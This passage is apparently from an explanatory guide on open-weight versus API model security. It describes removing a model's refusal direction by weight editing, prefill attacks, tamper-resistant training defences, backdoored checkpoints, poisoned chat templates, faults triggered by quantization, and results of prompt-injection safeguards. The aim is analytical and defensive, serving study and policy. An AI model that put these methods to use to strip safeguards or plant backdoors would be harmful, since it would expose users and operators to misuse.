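*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from J.P. Morgan Chase, points out that hosted models can also have input filters, rate limits, monitoring and revocable access. An attacker who runs an open-weight model without these safeguards can try a thousand variants in private, combine an edit to the weights with a prefill of the kind that succeeded against nearly every model in the FAR.AI study, and keep whatever works.

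### The refusal direction

A language model carries a list of several thousand numbers for each token from layer to layer, and every layer adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked in these lists for a signal that controls refusal. They ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests and took the difference between the average activations:

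r = average of h(x) over harmful requests − average of h(x) over harmless requests

Here h(x) is the list of numbers at one layer once the model has read the request, and r is the refusal direction.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for harmful requests and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then r is (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Removing the direction means setting that number to zero for every request. Both averages become (0, 2), so later layers can no longer use the difference to decide whether to refuse. In a real model the direction is a mixture of thousands of numbers, but the idea is the same.

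The team tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous. Editing the weights can remove the direction permanently, with the same effect. The table shows how often six edited models gave harmful answers to 159 requests from the standard HarmBench set.

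| Model | Unedited (%) | Edited, default system prompt (%) | Edited, no system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama-2's default system prompt contains explicit safety rules, and the edited Llama-2 models still refused most requests when it was included. Qwen's prompt is minimal. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording alone didn't explain the gap between the two model families, and suggested that the families may respond differently to system prompts in general. The last column better indicates the risk, because anyone with the weights can omit the system prompt.

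The edit has little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by −0.7 to +1.5 points on school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common falsehoods, was the only test on which all of these models scored lower, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss. Editing a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computing and, unlike harmful fine-tuning, needed no examples of harmful answers.

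The refusal direction also helps to explain attacks that don't change the weights. In a test on one small Qwen model, the team took a string of characters that defeats refusals and added it to the end of harmful requests. The string strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while random strings of the same length didn't. The parts of the network that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the request, but their attention shifted to the string. The test covered only one string and one model, but Coalson and Hong later found similar suppression with six attacks on the prompt.

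The name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect. Arditi and colleagues say the direction could equally be a representation of harm or danger that leads the model to refuse.

### Several directions, one control

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients instead of subtracting averages to find refusal directions, favouring those whose removal changed little else. On Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the direction found by averaging lowered the TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing the optimised one lowered it only to 67.9. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average. Part of the drop caused by the original edit therefore came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

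The search also found many directions that control refusal. They form a cone, which contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular to one another. Adding any direction in the cone makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less. Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because a later layer may compute one from the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, in which removing one direction must leave the other's role in later layers unaffected, and still found several that passed.

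Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were close to 0 (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular).

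Adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused, with refusals of harmful and harmless requests rising together. The style of refusal differed. One direction might make the model cite a policy, while another might make it ask for missing information. Removing the safety direction ended most refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety.

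These studies correct the explanation of refusal more than the conclusion about security. Coalson and Hong showed on four ordinary models that even when several directions can each produce a refusal, removing one can stop the model from refusing. The remaining directions don't compensate unless a developer trains the model so that they do.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to keep safeguards in place when someone with the weights tries to remove them. One method, TAR, repeatedly simulates a harmful fine-tuning attack during training and adjusts the model so it would still refuse afterwards.

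Another method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Let g_harm be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_benign the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. A step of harmful fine-tuning with step size η changes the loss on ordinary answers by approximately

−η · (g_harm · g_benign)

SEAM trains a model so that the gradients of its loss on harmful tasks and on ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. When an attacker then fine-tunes the model to be more harmful, its loss on ordinary tasks rises and it gets worse at them.

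Both methods assume that the attacker has to teach the model something. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue that the model already has much of the harmful knowledge from pretraining, so an attacker only needs to get past the refusals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method, then tried using a fixed prefill and removing a refusal direction. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered in three test sets.

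| Test set | Defence | No attack | Prefill | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None | 5 | 10 | 97 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| HarmBench | None | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

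The last column counts a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, which overstates the attack's success. On BeaverTails, one version picked at random succeeded on only 4% of requests against SEAM. But an attacker can first compare versions on other requests. The best single version chosen that way succeeded on 58%, and the best ten together on 70%. The prefill did much worse, probably because it was a single general agreement, a type that was also weak in the FAR.AI study.

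The evidence that TAR is stronger is inconsistent. Kuo and colleagues report a rate of 33% in one table and 77% in another for what should be the same search on HarmBench. In a separate experiment with the same model and the BeaverTails set, direction removal succeeded on 83% of requests against TAR, compared with 26% in the table above. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0 to 47.4, a drop few users would accept, so some of its apparent resistance may come from a general loss of ability.

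The separate experiment also tested fine-tuning, the attack these defences were built to stop. After fine-tuning, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 76.6% of requests. Under five published defences, the rate ranged from 50.4% for TAR to 75.8%. SEAM reduced it only to 73.4%.

Kuo and colleagues propose their own defence, ART, which simulates direction removal during training. ART cut the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning attacks as effective as before. Combining ART with TAR lowered the success rate to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for direction removal. A smaller model trained with ART refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none.

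Coalson and Hong's training, which builds several separate routes to refusal, did better in a test on Llama 3 8B. When they removed all ten directions found during training, harmful answers rose from 0% to only 1%. In a variant that had to work around only the latest direction at each step, harmful answers rose to 97%. The last five directions were barely active on harmful requests, so Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse through mechanisms that a single direction can't capture. That would make removal harder, but it wouldn't prevent an attacker from training the refusals away.

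### Hiding the signal for refusal

An attacker can find a refusal direction because harmful and harmless requests produce different average activations. INSEP is a training method that reduces this difference while keeping the refusals. If p is the position of a request along the refusal direction, the method tries to lower

d = (average p for harmful − average p for harmless)² / (variance for harmful + variance for harmless)

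Suppose the two averages are 5 and 1 and each group has a variance of 1. Then d is (5 − 1)² / (1 + 1) = 8, and the groups hardly overlap. If training moves the averages to 3.1 and 2.9, d falls to 0.02, and subtracting the averages gives the attacker little useful information. The model still has to distinguish the requests to refuse the right ones, so it must do this in a way that still works after the attacker removes the estimated direction.

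Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four attacks that edit the weights and one prefill attack, and scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The AMRA defence disguises the internal signal for refusal.

| Defence | Harm after standard direction removal | Harm under the most successful attack | Coherent replies (%) |
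|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98 |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.12 | 54 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100 |

AMRA had the lowest harm scores, but almost half of the replies it produced were incoherent. With another defence, Llama 3.2 1B had an average harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests. Brugere and colleagues therefore combine harm, reply quality and general ability in one score. Across the eight models, INSEP averaged 0.80 on this score, compared with 0.56 for the next best defence and 0.47 for the undefended models. INSEP's lead was small on Mistral 7B, where it scored 0.63 and ART scored 0.61.

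The attacks mostly estimated the direction from prompts that overlap with INSEP's training data, although the team says the defence also held against an attacker who used separate prompts. The team did not test an attacker who searches the finished model for a better direction, as Wollschläger and colleagues' method does. It also left out harmful fine-tuning, which it treats as a separate threat, but an attacker with the weights can choose either fine-tuning or direction removal. ART had no effect on fine-tuning, so INSEP's success against direction removal is no reason to expect it to stop fine-tuning.

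### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Attacks on refusals matter less if the model lacks dangerous knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. A first filter flagged any document with two or more terms from a list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. In another version, a trained classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

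The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To test tamper resistance, they fine-tuned the models on biothreat-related text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, while attackers can typically undo earlier defences within a few hundred steps. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge, which is much more work than restoring access to knowledge a model already has.

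The test is a limited measure of danger because it uses harmless multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for knowledge useful in an attack. The researchers also trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% (guessing would give 25%), and a larger model would start with more knowledge to lose.

Filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breakers, which interrupt harmful processing, helped prevent this. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then supplied documents. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't have the information and wouldn't know where to find it.

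### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also attack its own model before release to find out what others could make it do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the open reasoning model in the FAR.AI study. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with expert staff, good training data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

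Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, including to remove its refusals. "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" (2025) describes how OpenAI tested this on its gpt-oss model. OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0% without damaging the model's general ability. It then trained the model to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity and in biology, where the model could use a web browser.

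On one test of long answers about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human experts, a change that a developer who measured only refusals would have missed. But the model stayed below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

Wallace and colleagues compared the trained gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that had its refusals removed. Gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

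According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after Wallace and colleagues gave it harmful training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues hadn't given the other open models the same training, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do with them. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

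OpenAI's team had better training tools than almost any outsider, so the test was demanding. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result reflects the training methods and rival models available in August 2025. The weights remain available as training methods improve, so the worst case could become worse without any change to the released files.

OpenAI had also roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data. gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability without that reduction, so the reduction seems to have made little difference. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who tried to remove almost all of the relevant text, because a model can learn the same facts from half as many documents.

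### When the downloader is the victim

Suppose the lamp shop uses an open model that a stranger has adapted for customer service. If the stranger tampered with the weights or the files that come with them, the shop will be running a compromised model on its own server, with access to its refund function.

A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. A **backdoored checkpoint** behaves normally until a cue appears, such as a brand of lamp, and then does something else, such as giving customers a false returns address. Ordinary tests would mostly miss the backdoor, as with the one Qi and colleagues trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a phrase as its cue. A provider could at least search the training data for possible cues, but a shop that gets a checkpoint from a stranger has only the weights and the stranger's description of them.

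The shop could fine-tune the model on its own chats, which might weaken a backdoor by chance. But Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor could easily survive if its cue is unlike anything in those chats.

An attacker can influence a model without changing its weights by altering its **chat template**. The template is usually a small program that comes with the model, and it can include conditions. A tampered one could add a line to the system prompt whenever a customer mentions a refund, and the model would treat that line as the operator's instruction. The shop's own system prompt would look correct, and so would its logs if they recorded messages before the template was applied. The attacker can therefore poison the system prompt without access to the shop's application.

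The third kind of fault appears only after **quantization**, which saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so small businesses often quantize the models they run. Quantization rounds many slightly different weights to the same value, and an attacker can exploit the difference between the original and rounded versions.

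An attacker who knows how people usually compress models can choose the published weights so that a fault appears only after compression. In a toy example, a model gives the false returns address only when the sum of three weights is below 1.85. Each published weight is 0.64, so the sum is 1.92 and the model passes every test. If compression rounds the weights to one decimal place, each becomes 0.6, the sum falls to 1.8 and the fault appears. Rounding may also weaken refusals by accident, so models published in good faith need testing after compression too.

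The simplest protection is to download the weights from the original developer and compare each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since it was published, but the developer's version could still have faults. The check also doesn't help with a version adapted by a stranger, because its weights are supposed to differ from the original.

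A template is short enough to read, so the shop can compare it with the developer's original. It can also send several kinds of message and inspect the full token sequence that its server passes to the model for each, since a condition in the template may apply to only one kind. The shop can compress the model itself, starting from the developer's full-precision weights. It should then test the compressed model, because that is the one its customers will use.

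Behavioural tests should cover the shop's own products, couriers and common complaints as well as standard harmful requests. They can still miss a cue that nobody thought to include. The refund function can pay only to the card the customer used, which would protect the shop's money in that case but wouldn't stop the assistant from sending a customer's lamp to the wrong address.

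## Which routes an API offers and which an open release offers

The lamp shop's staff can use a language model through a consumer chat app, or its software can call one through a provider's API. The shop can also have another company host an open model for it, or download the weights and run the model itself. The ways the shop can influence the model depend on which option it chooses, and so do the ways an attacker can.

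### Four kinds of access

The table shows which routes are open as of autumn 2026. "Open" means the person or business using the model can use the route, and "closed" means they can't. The API column covers recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose older models often have more routes open.

| Route | Consumer chat app | Commercial API | Open model on another company's server | Downloaded weights |
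|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider writes it | Open, under the provider's rules | Open, though the host may add to it | Open |
| Fetched text and tool results | Open if the app searches the web | Open | Open | Open |
| Invented earlier turns | Closed | Open | Usually open | Open |
| Prefill | Closed | Closed since Claude Opus 4.6 | Host decides | Open |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Closed | Closed since Claude Opus 4.7, restricted on OpenAI's reasoning models | Host decides | Open |
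| Log probabilities, logit bias | Closed | Restricted on OpenAI's reasoning models | Host decides | Open |
| Forced tool call | Closed | Closed on Claude Opus 5.5, open on GPT-5 | Host decides | Open |
| Required output format | Closed | Open | Host decides | Open |
| Images | Open | Open | Open if the model accepts them | Open if the model accepts them |
| Fine-tuning | Closed | Closing at OpenAI | Host decides | Open |
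| Activations and weights | Closed | Closed | Usually closed | Open |

The provider's system prompt can make a model behave quite differently in a chat app than through an API. Anthropic measured how often two of its models acknowledged other points of view. Through the API, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so slightly less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (41.4% against 45.7%). On claude.ai, where Anthropic uses the system prompt to instruct Claude to treat viewpoints even-handedly, Sonnet 5.5 did so more often (60.2% against 52.9%). A researcher who tested only the API would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for app users on this measure.

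A company that hosts an open model can withhold settings and screen requests much as the provider of a closed model can. But its customers can move to another host or download the same weights, so its rules bind only people who can't or won't run the model themselves. That group is fairly large because big models need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. A model with 235 billion parameters, for example, takes about 118 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. However, an attacker can rent suitable machines by the hour.

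### How commercial APIs narrowed

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* date most of the changes to Claude, while OpenAI publishes a timetable for its fine-tuning service.

| Control | Change | Date | Reason given | Suggested substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Claude Opus 4.6 and later Opus models reject it | 5 February 2026 | Misuse, by implication | Structured outputs or instructions in the system prompt |
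| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models reject any value except the default | 16 April 2026 | None | Prompting |
| Turning reasoning off | Claude Fable 5 rejects it, Opus 5 rejects it at the two highest effort levels, and Opus 5.5 rejects it at every level | 9 June 2026 for Fable 5 | None | A lower effort level |
| Forced tool call | Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 reject it | 1 September 2026 for Fable 5.1 | None | Strict tool use, structured outputs or an instruction in the prompt |
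| New fine-tuning jobs | OpenAI closes its self-serve service in stages | 7 May 2026 to 6 January 2027 | None | None |

The clearest statement about a provider's motive for removing a route concerns prefill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 announces that prefill has been removed and calls prefill "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". It does not say that Anthropic removed prefill for this reason, but it gives no other. The card also warns that Opus 4.6 remains vulnerable, though less so than other models, to invented turns in which the assistant has already cooperated with misuse.

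Anthropic gives no comparable explanation for rejecting sampling settings. Its migration guide recommends prompting instead, and notes that setting the temperature to zero never guaranteed identical outputs. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* also explains how to replace forced tool calls, but not why the model no longer accepts them.

A change to an API can close a route whether or not it was made for that purpose. Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers to far more requests when they left GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning empty. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons, so its callers can't do the same. Nobody has shown that skipping the reasoning would weaken Claude's refusals by a similar amount.

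The substitutes suggested for a closed route can also restore part of it. Anthropic recommends structured outputs in place of prefill, but Zhang and colleagues showed through their attacks that a schema can act as a prefill.

OpenAI's limits depend on whether the model is reasoning. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, says the reasoning models don't currently support settings including temperature, top-p, log probabilities and logit bias, but doesn't explain why. LiteLLM, a company whose software translates requests between providers, says GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting while reasoning is on.

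With reasoning turned off, support for log probabilities varied between OpenAI's models, according to developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One developer reports that GPT-5.1 returned the log probabilities of up to five candidate tokens at each position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log probability but gave a server error when the request asked for two or more candidates. Another developer later got GPT-5.4 to accept a request for 20, but the same request to its smaller version still failed. These are users' reports, and some of the errors look more like faults than policy. An operator who relies on log probabilities, as the lamp shop might to decide which complaints need a human, can't assume that the next model will return them.

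OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations new to fine-tuning. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't create jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI says it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but gives no reason for closing the service.

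Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer that tuned GPT-4.1 on 5 January could lose the tuned model nine days later, unless it arranged dedicated capacity with OpenAI.

It is less clear which settings Google's API accepts now. In 2025, Wang and colleagues could get five log probabilities per position from Gemini 2.5 models and have them continue a partial reply, and Google's Vertex AI didn't screen the fine-tuning data that Murphy and colleagues uploaded. Google has since released newer models, and these results may not apply to them.

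OpenRouter, a reseller that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the withdrawn sampling settings for Claude Opus 4.7, whereas Anthropic's own API returns an error. A developer who set the temperature to zero through OpenRouter would therefore be testing the model at its default temperature.

### What only a server can do

A provider that runs the server can inspect every request before the model receives it and every reply before it leaves. Anthropic runs safety classifiers for Claude Fable 5 on the request and again while the model writes. If a classifier flags something, the API returns a refusal, and the operator's software can retry the request on another model. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added a biology classifier alongside the cybersecurity one. Refused requests count against the customer's rate limit, which slows an attacker who wants to try hundreds of variants.

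A company other than the model's developer can run the server. Sample responses in Microsoft's guide include the results of Azure's own filters, which check prompts for jailbreaks, hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and check replies for protected text and code.

Classifiers can be stricter for some customers than for others. Anthropic lets people who do legitimate security work, such as testing a company's network with its permission, apply for reduced restrictions on cybersecurity requests. It offers Claude Mythos 5 only to participants in Project Glasswing. A developer that publishes weights can write such conditions into a licence, but can't check who is running the model.

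Logs let a provider look for patterns that can't be seen in a single request. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5, so a business that has promised customers that nobody will store their messages can't use it. OpenAI asks operators who serve individual users to send a stable, privacy-protecting identifier for each user. If one of the lamp shop's customers kept asking for help with malware, the identifier could let OpenAI trace the requests to that customer instead of blocking the whole shop. OpenAI also lists misalignment monitoring among its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

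A provider can also fix a problem for all users at once. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues showed how to recover a model's last layer. A provider can withdraw a model, too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and announced on 1 July that it had restored access, so customers must have lost access in between.

How well a classifier covers the routes depends on what it reads. One that reads only the user's message will miss a harmful request in a schema or an image. One that reads the finished reply can catch weapons instructions whether the attacker used a prefill, a sampling setting or a fine-tuned model to get them. Neither classifier helps much against a poisoned system prompt that gives customers a false returns address, because the address looks ordinary. They also don't prevent an attacker from learning about the model through log probabilities,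 since the requests and replies can all be harmless.

### How much added safeguards stop

Anthropic measured the effect of its safeguards against hijacks of models that browse the web. In each of 389 scenarios, an automated attacker had ten attempts to plant an instruction in material that the model would read or see in a screenshot. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded when the models used their standard level of reasoning.

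| Model | No added safeguards | Earlier safeguards | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.83 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.20 | 1.03 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.36 | 1.54 | 2.06 |

The safeguards helped the weakest model, Sonnet 4.5, the most, reducing the number of scenarios in which it was hijacked from 192 to six or eight. With them, it resisted hijacks slightly better than Opus 4.6 did without them. This is strong evidence that safeguards on the server can compensate for a model that is easily hijacked.

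The updated safeguards let attacks through in only two more scenarios on each model, and Anthropic reports 15 times fewer false alarms in live traffic. That is probably a good trade for a shop, whose customers would notice an assistant that kept stopping for no reason.

Attacks succeeded much more often in a harder test, in which the model operated a whole computer and a strong attacker had optimised its methods against Claude. With the updated safeguards, the attacker's success rate was 10% after one attempt and 64.3% after 200. Anthropic expects lower rates in practice because it simplified these scenarios and made sure the model would always find the planted text. Still, an attacker who can try repeatedly may eventually get through both the model and the safeguards.

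These tests cover third-party text and screenshots, but not misuse, where the evidence on classifiers is more mixed. In the schema attacks on GPT-4o, a filter stopped nearly all simple attempts, but most of the more elaborate ones still succeeded. A low attack success rate on one route therefore isn't evidence of a low rate on another, even with the same classifier.

### Why nobody can recall a release

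A developer that publishes weights can take down its own copy, change the licence or ask people to delete theirs. None of this affects a file on somebody else's disk. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model and each has a 99% chance of complying with a request to delete it. The chance that all of them comply is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. Popular models have far more downloads than that, and one remaining copy is enough to make more.

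A corrected version doesn't solve the problem either. Honest users such as the lamp shop will probably install it, but someone who benefits from the fault will keep the old one. When the model runs on the provider's server instead, the provider can move every customer to the new version, including those who would rather stay on the old one.

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could influence it in the same ways as an openly released model. They could run it without the provider's classifiers, logs or account bans, and could prefill replies, remove the refusal direction or train it on anything.

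A stolen model could be more dangerous than an openly released one of the same ability. A developer that plans to publish weights can filter dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and can test how dangerous others could make the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A developer that plans to keep the weights private may leave that material in and rely on classifiers to block misuse. Stealing the weights removes whatever protection the server provided. Securing them therefore helps keep the other safeguards working, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under a standard that covers both security and deployment.

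### The dispute over open release

People who favour open release can point to research that outsiders could not have done without it. Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction and Kwon's on prefills both needed access to activations. They published their results, so every developer could learn from them, including those that keep their weights private.

Open weights also let researchers keep studying the same model. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o, nobody outside the company can check a published claim about it by rerunning the model through the ordinary API. With a downloaded model, a sceptic can rerun the experiment on exactly the same weights, even ten years later.

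An open release also gives users control. The lamp shop can keep its customers' photos on its own machines, read the complete input its model receives, and stay on a version that works. It doesn't have to accept a new system prompt someone else wrote overnight, as Grok's users did in July 2025. Open release also keeps a few companies from deciding what everyone else may ask a model to do.

On misuse, the best argument for open release is that a release should be judged by the risk it adds. If an attacker can already download a model of similar ability, another one adds little risk. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it decided to release gpt-oss.

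The case against open release starts from how cheaply people can remove safeguards. Removing the refusal direction costs a few dollars, and no defence in the studies above reliably withstood both that edit and fine-tuning. A developer should therefore assume that an openly released model will do anything it can for anyone who asks. If it could help a novice make a biological weapon, the benefit to many honest users wouldn't make up for the harm from one successful attack.

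This argument is stronger because publishing weights is irreversible, and that holds even if a disaster is unlikely. A developer that keeps the weights private can still publish them next year, when it knows more about what the model can do, but it can't take them back once they are public. Researchers and businesses go without the model while the developer waits, but publishing the weights ends that problem. Withdrawing them wouldn't end the harm from a mistaken release, because other people would already have copies.

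Opponents also respond to the argument from added risk by pointing out that each release adds to what is already available, so the next developer will compare its model with a higher baseline. Ten releases could each add little risk but together add a great deal. The comparison is still sound for any one decision, but it can't justify a whole series of them.

Open models are about four months behind closed ones, according to an estimate that Edwards and Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI published in May 2026. Both sides can use this estimate. Supporters of open release can argue that keeping one model closed delays misuse by only about four months. Opponents can reply that four months after a dangerous ability is first seen on a monitored server, it may be available without monitoring, which leaves very little time to develop a vaccine or repair vulnerable software. The estimate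 covers models in general, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. For example, filtering the training data might lengthen it for biology.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how dangerous a particular model could become once someone removes its safeguards. The benefits to research and users make a strong case for releasing a model that would add little danger even then. But if the model would give real help with mass-casualty weapons, the fact that a release can't be undone should outweigh those benefits. Borderline models are difficult to judge because a developer can test only with today's training methods, while attackers will also have later ones.

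### What outside auditors lose

When an API provider closes a route, people who use it to look for faults lose it too. An auditor might use a prefill to see how a model behaves once it has begun to cooperate, log probabilities to detect rare behaviour, and fine-tuning to see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

Log probabilities save a great deal of work when the auditor has a particular reply in mind. If the API also lets the auditor place text in the reply, its probability is easy to calculate:

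log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the reply's token at position t. If the reply's probability is 1 in 10,000, an auditor without log probabilities has to sample about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The formula covers only one exact wording, and a harmful answer can take many forms, so an auditor who wants the overall rate of harmful answers has to sample replies even with log probabilities.

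Anthropic withdrew prefill from customers but kept it for its own use. In its automated audits, one model interviews another in thousands of simulated situations, and the interviewing model can still write the start of Claude Opus 4.6's replies. Anthropic says this has "some modest additional value" for getting the model to describe itself. It tells the model that scores the audits not to treat behaviour obtained this way as an opportunity for real misuse, since customers can't use prefill. Outsiders can run Petri, a public toolkit based on the same kind of audit, but they can't use prefill on the public API, so they can't measure how much they miss without it.

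Losing fine-tuning is probably more serious, because much of the research on emergent misalignment depended on fine-tuning OpenAI's models. From January 2027, outsiders won't be able to repeat that work through OpenAI's self-serve service. They can still use open models, but emergent misalignment varied between models, so results from an open model may not carry over to a closed one.

Refusals also make dangerous abilities harder to measure. A model can score zero on a test because it refuses to answer, as gpt-oss did on one of OpenAI's biology tests. Partly for this reason, Anthropic tests versions of its models that lack safety training. An outsider with only the public API may record a refusal without learning whether the model knew the answer.

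Providers can reduce these losses by giving selected outsiders more access than customers get. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs tested Opus 4.6 for its system card. When Anthropic retires a model, researchers can apply for continued access through a separate programme. Such arrangements let auditors work without reopening a route to everybody. But the provider chooses the auditors and the terms, whereas anyone can examine an open model without its developer's permission.
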